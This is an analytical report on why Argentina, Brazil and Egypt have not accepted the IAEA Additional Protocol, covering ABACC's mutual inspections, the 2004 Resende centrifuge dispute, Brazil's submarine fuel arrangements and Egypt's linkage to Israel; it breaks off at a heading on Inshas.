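States with nuclear facilities accept the protocol more often than states without any. Calculated from the Ban Monitor's figures, 54 of 64 states with facilities have accepted (84 percent), compared with 84 of 124 without (68 percent). If the burden of inspection were the main deterrent, states with facilities should accept less often. The EU, which joined as a block, explains some of the difference. But even if all 26 of its non-nuclear-weapon members had facilities, excluding them would leave 28 of 38 states with facilities accepting (74 percent), still above 68 percent.

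States with a nuclear industry may accept the Protocol because they have neighbours and suppliers to reassure, and ratifying it is probably the clearest signal a government can send that its intentions are peaceful. Countries that had given up secret weapons programs had the most to prove, and South Africa accepted in 2002, Libya in 2006 and Iraq in 2012. Another possible reason is that the IAEA concentrates its persuasion on states with substantial nuclear activities.

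Efforts to persuade states to accept the Protocol have had mixed results. An IAEA account from about 2004, preserved by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, names five countries whose officials had come to Vienna to discuss safeguards agreements and Protocols. Of these, Cuba and Switzerland had Protocols in force by early 2005, and Morocco's took effect in 2011. Belarus signed one but has not brought it into force, and Saudi Arabia never signed. Japan now organises a group of governments that promotes the Protocol. Most of the states that have accepted it recently are small.

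A state's relations with the United States are a poor guide to whether it held out. Belarus, Iran, Syria and Venezuela were on bad terms with Washington for most of the period, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were partners of some kind. Cuba, which had argued during the negotiation that the Protocol did not apply to it, accepted one over four years before the United States did.

Regional treaties have done a little to spread the Protocol. The Central Asian treaty is the only nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty that requires its members to have a Protocol, and all five do. But three of them already had one in force before they signed the treaty in 2006, so the treaty can account for at most two acceptances, those of Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

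Of the ways to press states to accept the Protocol, governments have used trade least. In February 2004 President Bush proposed letting only states that had signed the Protocol import equipment for civilian nuclear programs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group never agreed to this, and in 2011 it adopted a much weaker rule. That rule covers only enrichment and reprocessing technology, and it also admits buyers that instead have a regional inspection arrangement like the one between Argentina and Brazil. Few countries want to buy this technology and few exporters want to sell it, so the rule puts pressure on very few states.

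Conditions seem to have worked where a buyer wanted something specific. The United Arab Emirates signed in April 2009, while it was negotiating a nuclear trade agreement with the United States, and had its Protocol in force by the end of 2010. India had insisted in 1997 that the Protocol did not concern it, but signed its limited version eight months after the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted its ban on nuclear sales to India. These are only two cases, and both governments got a great deal in return. States that can already buy reactors and fuel without a Protocol, such as Argentina and Brazil, have no such reason to sign.

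## Argentina: a regional inspectorate in place of the Protocol

Argentina and Brazil are the only holdouts where two agencies inspect nuclear plants, the IAEA and the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which the two countries have inspected each other since 1992. Argentina treats these mutual inspections as a good substitute for the Protocol, and exporting countries have partly accepted this view.

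### Two programs outside the treaty

Neither Argentina nor Brazil joined the NPT when it opened. The Argentine ambassador José María Ruda called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", because it bound countries without nuclear weapons and let five others keep theirs. Over the next two decades both countries developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection, and Argentina also worked on separating plutonium. In November 1983, weeks before its military rulers gave up power, Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant it had secretly built in Patagonia. This broke no agreement, since the IAEA's safeguards in Argentina covered only particular items. Argentina never decided to build a bomb, but Brazil had no way to verify that.

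Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved under elected governments. In 1986 the two countries promised to inform and help each other in a nuclear accident. On 18 July 1991, the day the IAEA's Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, they signed an agreement that limits both to peaceful uses of nuclear energy, places all their nuclear material under a common accounting system and sets up ABACC to run it. It came into force that December, after both congresses ratified it.

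The IAEA became involved through a second treaty, which the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991. This Quadripartite Agreement, published as INFCIRC/435, serves as the comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) for both countries. It took effect on 4 March 1994, according to ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23 reunión del Comité de Enlace* (2025). Argentina therefore accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material a year before it joined the NPT in 1995. Brazil joined in 1998.

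The best argument for ABACC is that Argentina and Brazil, which had rejected the NPT as unequal, agreed to almost the same inspections once they had an arrangement that gave each the same rights over the other. Inspectors probably would not have got into Pilcaniyeu so soon any other way.

### How the two countries inspect each other

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a small organisation balanced strictly between Argentina and Brazil. A Commission of four, two from each country, sets its policy. The Secretariat in Rio de Janeiro has six Argentine officers, six Brazilian officers and eleven support staff. An Argentine and a Brazilian serve as Secretary and Deputy Secretary, swapping roles each year.

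ABACC has no full-time inspectors. Each government nominates people who work in its own nuclear industry, and the Secretariat calls them up for missions. Brazilians inspect Argentine plants and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. At the end of 2024 the list had 47 Argentines and 53 Brazilians, and 55 of them went on missions that year, for an average of about ten days each. ABACC considers it a strength that inspectors come from the industry, because someone who works at a fuel factory, for example, understands how such a factory runs.

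| ABACC's work in 2024 | In Argentina, by Brazilians | In Brazil, by Argentines |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under ABACC safeguards | 50 | 25 |
| Enrichment facilities among them | 2 | 3 |
| Checks of a full stocktaking | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Checks of a plant against its declared design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

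Brazil received far more inspector-days than Argentina with half as many facilities, partly because the Angra 2 power station was moving spent fuel into dry storage from April to September and inspectors had to be there almost continuously. Total inspections rose from 112 to 119 in 2025, according to ABACC. Marzo (2025), ABACC's Secretary in 2024, puts the total since inspections began at more than 3,500, over 350 of them unannounced.

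The IAEA inspects the same plants, and the Quadripartite Agreement requires the two agencies to avoid duplicating each other's work. They carry out joint inspections, coordinated by ABACC's inspectors, and use software that ABACC developed to audit the plants' books together. They also share seals, measuring instruments and surveillance cameras. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 cameras in the two countries. A Liaison Committee of the four parties meets every year, most recently in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

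The Quadripartite Agreement is based on the common system, so the IAEA has to take ABACC's findings into account, as Marzo stresses. The IAEA still draws its own conclusion about each country every year.

To check enrichment, inspectors have to sample uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas that goes through the centrifuges. ABACC developed its own method, which traps the gas in alumina pellets, and its inspectors first used it in a routine inspection in 2024, at an enrichment plant.

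### Why Argentina has not signed

Argentina argues publicly that ABACC is enough. At the 2026 NPT review conference, it called ABACC's safeguards more demanding than Article III of the treaty requires. In a speech there, *Discurso del Sr. Ministro de Relaciones Exteriores, Comercio Internacional y Culto*, the foreign minister offered ABACC as a model that other regions could copy.

The claim about Article III is correct, since the article requires only IAEA safeguards and a second team of inspectors goes further. But that proves little, because Iraq met the same requirement on paper throughout the 1980s.

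On 12 May 2026, Argentina asked the conference to change its draft text (Argentina, 2026). It wanted to add the word "voluntary" next to the Additional Protocol and to drop "as soon as possible" from the passage encouraging states to conclude one, because the phrase read like a deadline. It also proposed a paragraph recognising bilateral and regional inspection arrangements.

An IAEA resolution supports Argentina's use of the word "voluntary". The resolution, quoted by Hiroshima Prefecture's peace website, Hiroshima for Peace, calls joining the Protocol "the sovereign decision of any State". But it also encourages states to join "as soon as possible", which is more than Argentina was asking for.

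A more revealing request was to delete a sentence that, in Argentina's view, conflicted with the principle that states are the primary source of safeguards information. The Protocol exists largely because Iraq's own reports were a poor source. A government that holds to that principle disagrees with the Protocol itself, whatever it thinks of ABACC.

Brazil is probably another reason Argentina has not signed the Protocol, although none of these 2026 statements gives that reason. The two countries share a safeguards agreement, an inspectorate and much of the equipment, and the arrangement works because each side accepts whatever it asks of the other. If Argentina signed alone, the IAEA would have wider access in Argentina than in Brazil, and Brazil would look more isolated. Brazil has its own objections, which concern centrifuge secrets, submarine fuel and disarmament, and Argentina would be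 putting pressure on Brazil over all of them.

If Brazil signed, Argentina would probably find it easy to follow, since it would lose this reason for not signing and much of the argument based on ABACC. This is a guess about the government's motives, but it fits how the two countries have acted together in export-control talks.

### What ABACC does not look for

Critics answer that ABACC counts only what the two governments declare, and that nobody disputes that count. ABACC has no equivalent of the Protocol's wider declarations or complementary access, and every kind of visit in its 2024 figures is to a facility on its list.

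ABACC's inspectors, like the IAEA's before 1991, start from what the state has reported. If Argentina built a second Pilcaniyeu today and did not declare it, Brazilian inspectors would have no right to visit it. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection, but Argentina could refuse, as North Korea did.

Without a Protocol, the IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion for Argentina, however well ABACC works. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor urges Argentina to conclude a Protocol.

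ABACC checks plants against their declared designs and collects environmental samples for particle analysis, both of which the IAEA neglected at Tuwaitha. In 2024, ABACC made 61 of these checks and collected 56 samples. Secret work inside or right next to a declared plant would therefore be much harder to hide in Argentina than it was in Iraq.

Defenders could also argue that an engineer from Brazil's enrichment program who visits Argentine plants year after year, and knows the people there, might notice if the centrifuge specialists had disappeared to another job. They could add that Brazil has a strong reason to speak up, as the neighbour with most to fear from an Argentine bomb. I would give the first argument some weight and the second rather less.

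ABACC's two governments, Argentina and Brazil, are now close partners and reluctant to accuse each other. Each appoints two of the Commission's four members, so the Commission cannot outvote either government. Nobody has had to test the arrangement against a government that was hiding something.

At the review conference, Argentina insisted that Iran resolve the questions about its undeclared sites. That position is awkward because inspectors got into those sites under the Protocol, and Argentina has not given them the same access at home.

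### The suppliers' exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group came closest to penalizing Argentina for refusing the Protocol. Its members wanted stricter conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, the most sensitive items in nuclear trade, and one proposal was to require buyers to have a Protocol. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected from the outset (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). South Africa had already accepted the Protocol, so it was not objecting only to protect itself.

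The group works by consensus, so Argentina and Brazil, both members, could each block a rule aimed at them. To avoid this, the drafters included a clause about a "regional arrangement approved by the IAEA", which the Carnegie Endowment calls shorthand for ABACC. Turkey's objections held up the draft at the June 2010 meeting, and the group adopted a version at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in 2011.

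Under the Noordwijk text, a buyer should have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol. Until it has the Protocol, a regional accounting arrangement approved by the IAEA can take its place, as the Arms Control Association explains. This makes ABACC a stopgap, but the text sets no deadline for adopting the Protocol, so Argentina can rely on ABACC indefinitely.

The exemption gave Argentina fairly little commercial protection, because the country has its own enrichment technology and does not depend on buying it. The exemption probably mattered more because it removed political pressure. Argentina is a member of the group, and without the exemption it would not have met the group's own standard for customers. In 2026 it chaired the group for the fifth time.

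The suppliers had already relaxed their rules for India in 2008, which the Center on Global Energy Policy describes as in effect a third exception to the group's basic safeguards requirement. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that NPT members still had no consensus that the Protocol should be an essential part of safeguards, fifteen years after the Board approved it.

### Exports and the American agreement

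Argentina's nuclear ambitions have since grown. At the end of May 2026, Javier Milei's government announced a nuclear policy built around exports and foreign investment, according to Pollio's *Argentina deepens nuclear cooperation with US on next-generation reactors* (2026). iProfesional's *Argentina y Estados Unidos mantuvieron reuniones para una cooperación nuclear* (2026) reports that Argentina's nuclear secretary, Federico Ramos Napoli, went to Washington in August to offer American companies fuel-cycle services, complex components, engineering and training. Argentina then took its export plan to the IAEA's General Conference on 14 September, according to Caldero's *Argentina Takes Its Nuclear Export Plan to Vienna* (2026).

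Selling more abroad puts little pressure on Argentina to sign the Protocol, because suppliers' rules set conditions for the buyer. But its plans widen the gap in what the IAEA sees, because Argentina wants investment in uranium mining and, without a Protocol, does not have to declare its mines.

The United States has more leverage because American companies need a 123 agreement before they can export reactors, major components or nuclear material to Argentina. The current agreement took effect on 16 October 1997 and expires on 16 October 2027, according to Diario Panorama's *Argentina busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026). Argentine officials told the newspaper in August that negotiators had finished the new text in February and that they hoped to sign it before the end of 2026. The US Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review it. After that, if the text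 meets the requirements of US law, it can take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it.

Nothing public shows that Washington asked Argentina to adopt the Protocol, although an expiring agreement gave it a natural opportunity to do so, as it had with the United Arab Emirates in 2009. The official account of the February talks, the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina Joint Standing Committee* (2026), commits both sides to finishing the new agreement quickly. It endorses the NPT, effective IAEA safeguards and cooperation on export controls, but contains no reference to the Additional Protocol.

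Press reports suggest the same. The Rio Times' *Argentina Nuclear Industry Courts U.S. Investment at New York Summit* (2026) describes, in general terms, an emphasis on safeguards and IAEA oversight. *Argentina y Estados Unidos buscan acercar posiciones para desarrollar juntos el negocio* (2026), in the Argentine nuclear magazine U-238, reports that the Argentine and U.S. governments discussed the new RA-10 research reactor, uranium mining, small reactors and regional regulation when they met again in South Korea in the autumn.

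American negotiators may have raised the Protocol in private, but they had no legal need to. US law requires a partner without nuclear weapons to keep all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which Argentina already does, but it does not require a Protocol. Insisting on one would also have been hard after July, when the White House approved an agreement with Saudi Arabia that, as U-238 reported, does not require the Protocol either.

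## Brazil: centrifuge secrecy, naval fuel and disarmament

Brazil shares Argentina's safeguards agreement and mutual inspections, but it has more to keep private. Its navy developed the centrifuges that enrich Brazilian uranium and is now developing a reactor for a submarine. Brazilian governments have given three reasons for refusing the Protocol. They say that the centrifuges are a commercial secret, that the submarine's fuel falls under special rules that do not depend on a Protocol, and that the nuclear-armed states should disarm before they ask others to accept more safeguards.

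Other governments have some reason to be cautious about the navy's program. It began in 1979 under military rule, as part of an effort that included building a bomb. Brazil gave up trying to build a bomb in 1990, according to *Programa nuclear da Marinha lidera gasto militar brasileiro*, a news agency report in Bahia Notícias from August 2026. Brazil's constitution limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes.

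### The panels at Resende

In 2004 Brazil had large uranium deposits but sent the ore to Canada and then Europe for processing before making it into fuel at home. It was building its own enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Morrison writes in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* that the plant was meant to supply Brazil's power stations and eventually to sell enriched uranium abroad.

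Early that year, IAEA inspectors at Resende found parts of the site and its equipment covered up. Brazil's science ministry, quoted by the news agency ANBA, said the inspectors had visited in February and March and that only the centrifuge area was closed to them. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil let them do little more in April than watch uranium arrive and leave.

Brazil said its centrifuges were up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw them. It offered tests on the uranium entering and leaving the plant and on the surrounding area. These tests would have caught anyone diverting declared uranium, but there are other ways to cheat at an enrichment plant.

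Uranium gas passes through many centrifuges joined by pipes, and each one raises the share of uranium-235 a little. An operator could feed in unreported uranium, or connect the machines in a longer chain to reach weapon grade. Checks on the declared containers would probably miss both. The pipes and valves show where gas can enter and leave and how the machines connect, so they are what an inspector most needs to see. The size and speed of the centrifuges show how much the plant could enrich in a year and whether it has spare capacity.

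The settlement followed this distinction fairly closely. Panels about two metres high surrounded the centrifuges, and in September Brazil proposed lowering them just enough to reveal the tubes. On 19 October inspectors saw the pipes and valves, but other components stayed hidden. IAEA technicians returned from 16 to 18 November. The science minister, Eduardo Campos, then announced that the agency had verified the plant's design and that the plant would start up before the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* reported that an IAEA spokeswoman said the agency was still assessing how to inspect it. MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported that the agency had accepted Brazil's restrictions by 26 November. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006.

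The IAEA seems to have given up judging the plant's capacity by eye, but it kept the view that would reveal a hidden feed point or a rearranged chain of centrifuges. Keeping that view was the better thing to insist on.

### Was there a secret to protect?

Brazil said the technology had taken 20 years of research and a billion dollars, and Campos called it "100 percent Brazilian". The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, however, records persistent rumours that the panels hid a design obtained covertly, possibly from the European company Urenco or from Pakistan.

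The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* makes the most specific accusation. It cites evidence that Karl-Heinz Schaab and other experts helped Brazil, and infers that inspectors who saw Brazil's centrifuges might recognise Urenco's work. Schaab had worked for MAN, a German company whose former staff had helped Iraq with its centrifuges. Brazil arrested him in December 1996, and Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints to Iraq.

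That evidence is circumstantial. Brazil could also have started from a German design and then improved it, which would have given it both a commercial secret and an embarrassing one. The panels would have hidden either, so we cannot tell from the 2004 dispute which mattered more.

### Would managed access be enough?

The Resende arrangement is effectively managed access, and Brazil obtained it under its old safeguards agreement. Inspectors got into the centrifuge hall even though Brazil had refused the Protocol. Signing would not require Brazil to remove the panels, because the Protocol lets a state shield proprietary information. Germany and the Netherlands, which also have centrifuge plants with valuable designs, accepted the Protocol in April 2004, the same month that Brazil was restricting inspectors at Resende.

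Signing would change more for the places where Brazil makes and develops centrifuges. Brazil would have to declare its rotor workshops and their scale, which it can now keep secret, and inspectors with a question could ask to visit. It could cover sensitive machinery there too, but not hide that the workshops exist. Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold this information, because export customers rarely care how many rotors a supplier makes, though a navy might care a good deal.

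Brazil could fairly object to the timetable, since it took more than half a year to agree on what inspectors could see at one plant, and the Protocol's negotiators left no record of how a state and the IAEA should agree on shielding within a day. But a state can work out the arrangements for each site in advance, and Brazil has already done something similar. As construction of the navy's prototype reactor progressed, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA developed a way to check the building against its design without exposing sensitive parts. They tested it during a visit in September 2024, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Commercial secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse a Protocol, though it does justify negotiating one carefully.

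### Fuel for a submarine

The navy's submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, would carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium. Brazil justifies the submarine by pointing to its offshore waters, where it extracts close to 85 percent of its oil and 75 percent of its gas. It is designing and building the reactor and fuel itself. According to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the navy is building a prototype reactor on land at its Aramar complex in São Paulo state, and plans to test the propulsion plant with steam from an ordinary boiler before loading any nuclear fuel.

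The August 2026 report projects that the submarine will not go to sea until 2038, 13 years after the original deadline, though Naval News' *Brazil’s nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group* gives a delivery date of 2034 or later.

The NPT bans nuclear weapons but not other military uses of nuclear material, and negotiators of the 1972 model safeguards agreement expected that some states might want nuclear-powered ships. Article 14 of the model lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a use once it has agreed an arrangement with the IAEA. The agency's consent covers matters such as timing and reporting, but not approval of the military activity or access to its classified details.

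Article 13 of Brazil's agreement with Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA serves the same purpose but is worded more softly. It applies "special procedures" while the material powers a submarine or a prototype. In a paper for the NPT review conference, Brazil (2022) presented these procedures as safeguards in a different form and promised that the IAEA would still be able to draw its yearly conclusion. ABACC would keep a record of the total quantity and composition of the fuel. Spent fuel would return to ordinary safeguards once it reached long-term storage, and Brazil has no plans to reprocess it. Brazil also said that IAEA inspectors already have access to the navy's nuclear facilities and will continue to have it.

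No state has ever agreed such procedures for a submarine. A Brazilian navy journal article, *Aplicação de procedimentos especiais de salvaguardas* (2024), lists six countries that have obtained nuclear submarines, all of which have nuclear weapons. Inspectors cannot count fuel inside a vessel on patrol and may not be allowed to know its design. Until the fuel is removed, possibly years after loading, the IAEA would have to rely on records, seals and whatever else the two sides can devise.

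The Protocol matters most for the risk that remains. A government that diverted low-enriched submarine fuel would still have to enrich it further to make a bomb, probably at an undeclared plant. Without a Protocol, the IAEA has few ways to look for such a plant, and Brazil, unlike most states, has the people and factories to build one. The submarine and the Protocol are therefore connected in practice, whatever the legal position.

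### How far the talks have got

According to the latest public accounts, Brazil and the IAEA have talked for more than four years without reaching an arrangement. The dates up to 2024 come from the IAEA. Shimizu (2025) described the next stage for Japan in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*. The last entry comes from the August 2026 news agency report.

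| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Brazil tells the IAEA that it wants to discuss special procedures |
| May 2022 | Brazil submits a proposal, and talks begin the next day |
| October–November 2022 | IAEA staff visit the facilities and present an outline of possible measures |
| May 2023 | Brazil sends preliminary design information through ABACC |
| September 2024 | Brazil sends updated designs for the prototype reactor |
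| November 2025 | Japan tells the Board that the technical discussions have accelerated |
| August 2026 | Negotiations continue |

The submarine's timetable leaves more than a decade to agree on an arrangement, but Article 13 also covers prototypes. If Brazil wants to keep the fuel for its prototype reactor on land under special procedures, it will need the arrangement by the time it fuels that reactor. Any arrangement will then go to the Board of Governors for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the Board must approve it.

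An exporting country's Protocol gives the IAEA a partial view of that country's customers, even those that have refused the Protocol, as Brazil has. According to the IAEA, press reports during the French president's visit to Brazil in March 2024 said that France would continue to help with the submarines. The IAEA wrote to France in May and asked for any relevant information under France's Protocol. France replied in October that it had worked with Brazil on the conventional components since 2008 and would go on reporting anything its Protocol required. The reply revealed little, but Brazil could not prevent the IAEA from asking.

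Brazil insisted in a 2022 paper that its right to use nuclear material for propulsion does not depend on signing a Protocol. Article 13 contains no such condition, but Brazil may still need to sign one for political reasons. Diplomats in Vienna told the Brazilian newspaper Folha that approval would almost certainly require a Protocol, according to The Rio Times. Brazilian officers complained in 2026 that the IAEA wanted Brazil to sign and that the nuclear powers were applying pressure. Both accounts are anonymous, and the officers have an interest in blaming outsiders for a late and expensive project.

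### Australia's submarines

Australia has had a Protocol in force since 1997 and has pursued nuclear submarines with Britain and the United States since 2021, under a partnership called AUKUS. If the Protocol were what the IAEA needed to settle the terms, Australia should be well ahead of Brazil.

Australia is not far ahead of Brazil, if at all, in settling safeguards for naval nuclear propulsion. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) credits Australia with supplying the required information under both its safeguards agreement and its Protocol. Yet the British Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) still describes the arrangement as yet to be agreed. China keeps putting the subject on the Board's agenda, which the three AUKUS partners call politically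 motivated. Australia has faced long talks and suspicion even with a Protocol.

The Additional Protocol does give the IAEA a better idea of what else is going on in a country. The agency can look for undeclared work throughout Australia, and could still do so while some fuel was at sea. In Brazil, the agency could say only that the material it knew about was accounted for.

The two programs also carry different risks. Australia plans to receive its reactors sealed and already fuelled with highly enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker could use without enriching it further. Brazil's fuel would be much less dangerous, but Brazil would make it at home with its own enrichment technology. Neither program is clearly safer, and wider access for inspectors would help with both.

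South Korea has now joined them. In September 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that South Korea had formally asked to start talks under Article 14, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). South Korea also restated its commitment to its Protocol. It hopes to launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s, possibly before Brazil. Of the three countries in these talks, only Brazil has no Protocol.

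Australia is unlikely to press Brazil, though. In November 2025, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, welcomed Brazil's talks and defended every state's right to hold confidential discussions with the Secretariat, but did not ask Brazil to sign anything. Australia will soon need the same Board to accept its own arrangement and has little to gain from inviting governors to add conditions.

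### Disarmament as a condition

Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy made an old complaint about the NPT official policy. Brazil would accept no additions to the treaty that widened its restrictions until the nuclear-armed states had made progress on their own disarmament. The Additional Protocol is the obvious target, although it adds to a safeguards agreement and does not change the treaty itself.

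Brazilian diplomats have since tended to make legal arguments. The 2022 paper calls signing a Protocol "a voluntary, sovereign decision" and does not tie it to disarmament. At the 2026 review conference, Brazil argued that the basic safeguards agreement remains the standard the NPT requires, and that no one can make a Protocol a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. This position is easier to defend because Brazil does not have to say how much disarmament would be enough for it to sign.

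In July 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva raised the older grievance again, complaining that Brazil had joined the NPT while the established powers kept their arsenals and other countries acquired their own. He also argued that Brazil needed to arm itself. The journalists who reported the speech heard a hint of regret about joining.

The evidence supports Brazil's complaint about disarmament. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 9,745 warheads available for use at the beginning of 2026, up from 9,272 in 2017, with an increase every year. Their total stockpile, which includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, fell by 144 in 2025 to 12,187. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal for the first time in decades, and the Monitor finds no disarmament initiative under consideration anywhere.

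But disarmament is probably not what keeps Brazil from signing. During the negotiation, Brazil had asked for a threshold of 50 or 60 Protocols. The number passed that in the mid-2000s, and Brazil still did not sign. In 2010 the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their deployed long-range warheads, which was at least some of the progress the strategy called for, and Brazil again did not sign. Neither event obliged Brazil to sign, but either was an opportunity if its government was waiting for one.

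Austria, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa also criticise the nuclear powers and support the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but they have accepted the Protocol without waiting for disarmament. Wider inspection protects neighbours and rivals that have no nuclear weapons, so a state that refuses it to punish the nuclear powers leaves those countries less protected.

The best defence of Brazil's condition is that bargaining worked once, in 1997, when the five nuclear-weapon states made offers in response to complaints about unequal burdens. But Brazil now has only a handful of fellow holdouts, whose grievances are different, and nothing suggests that any nuclear-armed government has changed its plans to win Brazil's signature.

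### Who would have to change their mind

The navy has the most to lose from wider inspection, because it developed the centrifuges and needs the reactor. It also has money and the president's backing. In 2025 its nuclear program received 1.4 billion reais, 4.5 times as much as the year before, and was the largest military investment for the first time in recent history. In August 2026 President Lula visited its headquarters and defended giving the submarine priority.

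The foreign ministry makes Brazil's case abroad. In December 2020, a year before Brazil told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss special procedures, the diplomat Marcelo Böhlke wrote a thesis for the ministry's senior course on the rules for naval propulsion in states without nuclear weapons. Civilian scientists and officials have also taken part. The science minister and the head of the National Nuclear Energy Commission spoke for Brazil during the Resende dispute.

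Some Brazilians disagree with the policy. José Goldemberg, a physicist and former minister, has argued publicly that Brazil should sign. Much of the case for signing is in Brazil's own papers, which describe a state with an impeccable record, no reprocessing plans and naval facilities already open to inspectors. Such a state has relatively little left to conceal. A president who accepted that argument would still have to overrule the navy, as German leaders overruled their industry after a call from the American president. There is no public record of a comparable push on Brazil.

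### What refusal has cost

Brazil has so far faced few penalties for refusing the Additional Protocol. Its enrichment plant at Resende opened on Brazil's terms. In September 2025 Brazil and the IAEA signed a new framework for technical cooperation through 2030, according to the IAEA's *Brazil Signs a Country Programme Framework (CPF) for 2025–2030*. The month before, the navy published two contracts with the French shipbuilder Naval Group for the submarine program, together worth more than €526 million. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on enrichment technology accepts ABACC in place of a Protocol, and Brazil already has its own centrifuges. The submarine is late, but funding and engineering problems explain the delay better than any foreign penalty.

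Brazil's losses from refusing the protocol are harder to see. It forgoes the broader conclusion and the lighter routine inspections that can follow from it. In its 2022 paper, Brazil boasts that it and Argentina are among the most inspected countries in the world, but some of those inspections probably result from refusing. Signing might reduce the IAEA's inspections, though ABACC's would continue.

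Brazil's secrecy also lost it some goodwill in 2004, when people compared Resende with Iran's concealed enrichment work. The damage faded, and the episode may even have taught Brazilian officials that holding out works. The submarine gives other governments a better opportunity to press Brazil to sign the Additional Protocol. IAEA staff could settle the Resende dispute directly with Brazil, but the arrangement for the submarine's fuel has to go before the IAEA Board, where many governments would like Brazil to sign.

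## Egypt: refusal tied to Israel

Egypt refuses to accept new inspection duties while Israel stays outside the NPT. This condition is clearer than Brazil's, since Brazil has never specified how much disarmament it wants to see before it would sign a Protocol. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA). Israel never joined, neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and keeps inspectors out of its reactor at Dimona.

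Egypt's grievance is older than the Protocol. During the negotiation, Egypt took the narrowest view of the IAEA's existing powers, and it tried and failed to win stricter terms for states outside the treaty. In a 2003 letter that the IAEA circulated to its members, Egypt complained that other countries' suspected programs attracted new methods and large sums of money, while Israel faced only "lukewarm verbal calls" to join the treaty.

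### Fairness and law

Egypt gave its fullest early explanation in December 2007, weeks after announcing that it would build nuclear power stations, in a speech that Foreign Minister Ahmed Aboul Gheit wrote and a deputy delivered. The Associated Press story in Daily News Egypt, *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*, began with Israel, reporting that Egypt would accept no additional commitment while Israel chose to stay out of the NPT. The Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat gave more space to trade. Aboul Gheit complained that some countries wanted to make the Protocol a precondition for nuclear supplies, although it was "a voluntary instrument that cannot be imposed". He argued that such conditions could leave developing countries permanently dependent on richer ones for nuclear energy.

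Israel could remove the first objection by joining the treaty, but the second would apply even if every state had joined.

Egypt still uses both. In its statement of 4 May 2026 to the NPT review conference, which the treaty's members hold roughly every five years, Egypt (2026) argued that the CSA is the only binding standard for checking that a nuclear program is peaceful. It also argued that making the Protocol compulsory would breach the treaty and add to the duties of states that keep their promises, while states outside the treaty have none. Egypt asked Israel by name to join the treaty immediately and unconditionally as a state without nuclear weapons. It did not promise to sign a Protocol if Israel joined.

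Egypt's complaint about fairness is strongest on nuclear trade, where it objected to exemptions for countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The obvious example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision to allow sales to India, which has nuclear weapons. Egypt has none and keeps all its declared material under safeguards, yet other governments are asking it to accept more. This is unequal treatment, although Israel has never received the same exemption as India.

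### The 1995 resolution

Egypt also believes that other governments have yet to fulfil a commitment they made in 1995. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, and that year its members extended it indefinitely without a vote. The same conference adopted a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, that called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In the general debate on 28 April 2026, Egypt (2026) described the resolution as part of the bargain that produced the extension, and as binding until it is carried out. On that view, governments that press Egypt to sign the Protocol are asking for a second concession before delivering what they promised in return for the first.

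Egypt's refusals have achieved very little so far. In 2010, NPT members called for a 2012 conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but it never met. Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in spring 2013. At the time, American and Israeli officials held that no zone was possible until Iran curbed its nuclear program, according to Common Dreams (2013). The United States then blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over another proposal for a meeting on the zone, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

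Arab states turned to the UN General Assembly, which in 2018 set up a yearly conference that needs no agreement from NPT members. It has held six sessions. Britain, Russia, China and France attend, but Israel and the United States do not, so the states attending cannot settle the question that matters most to Egypt.

### Unreported work at Inshas

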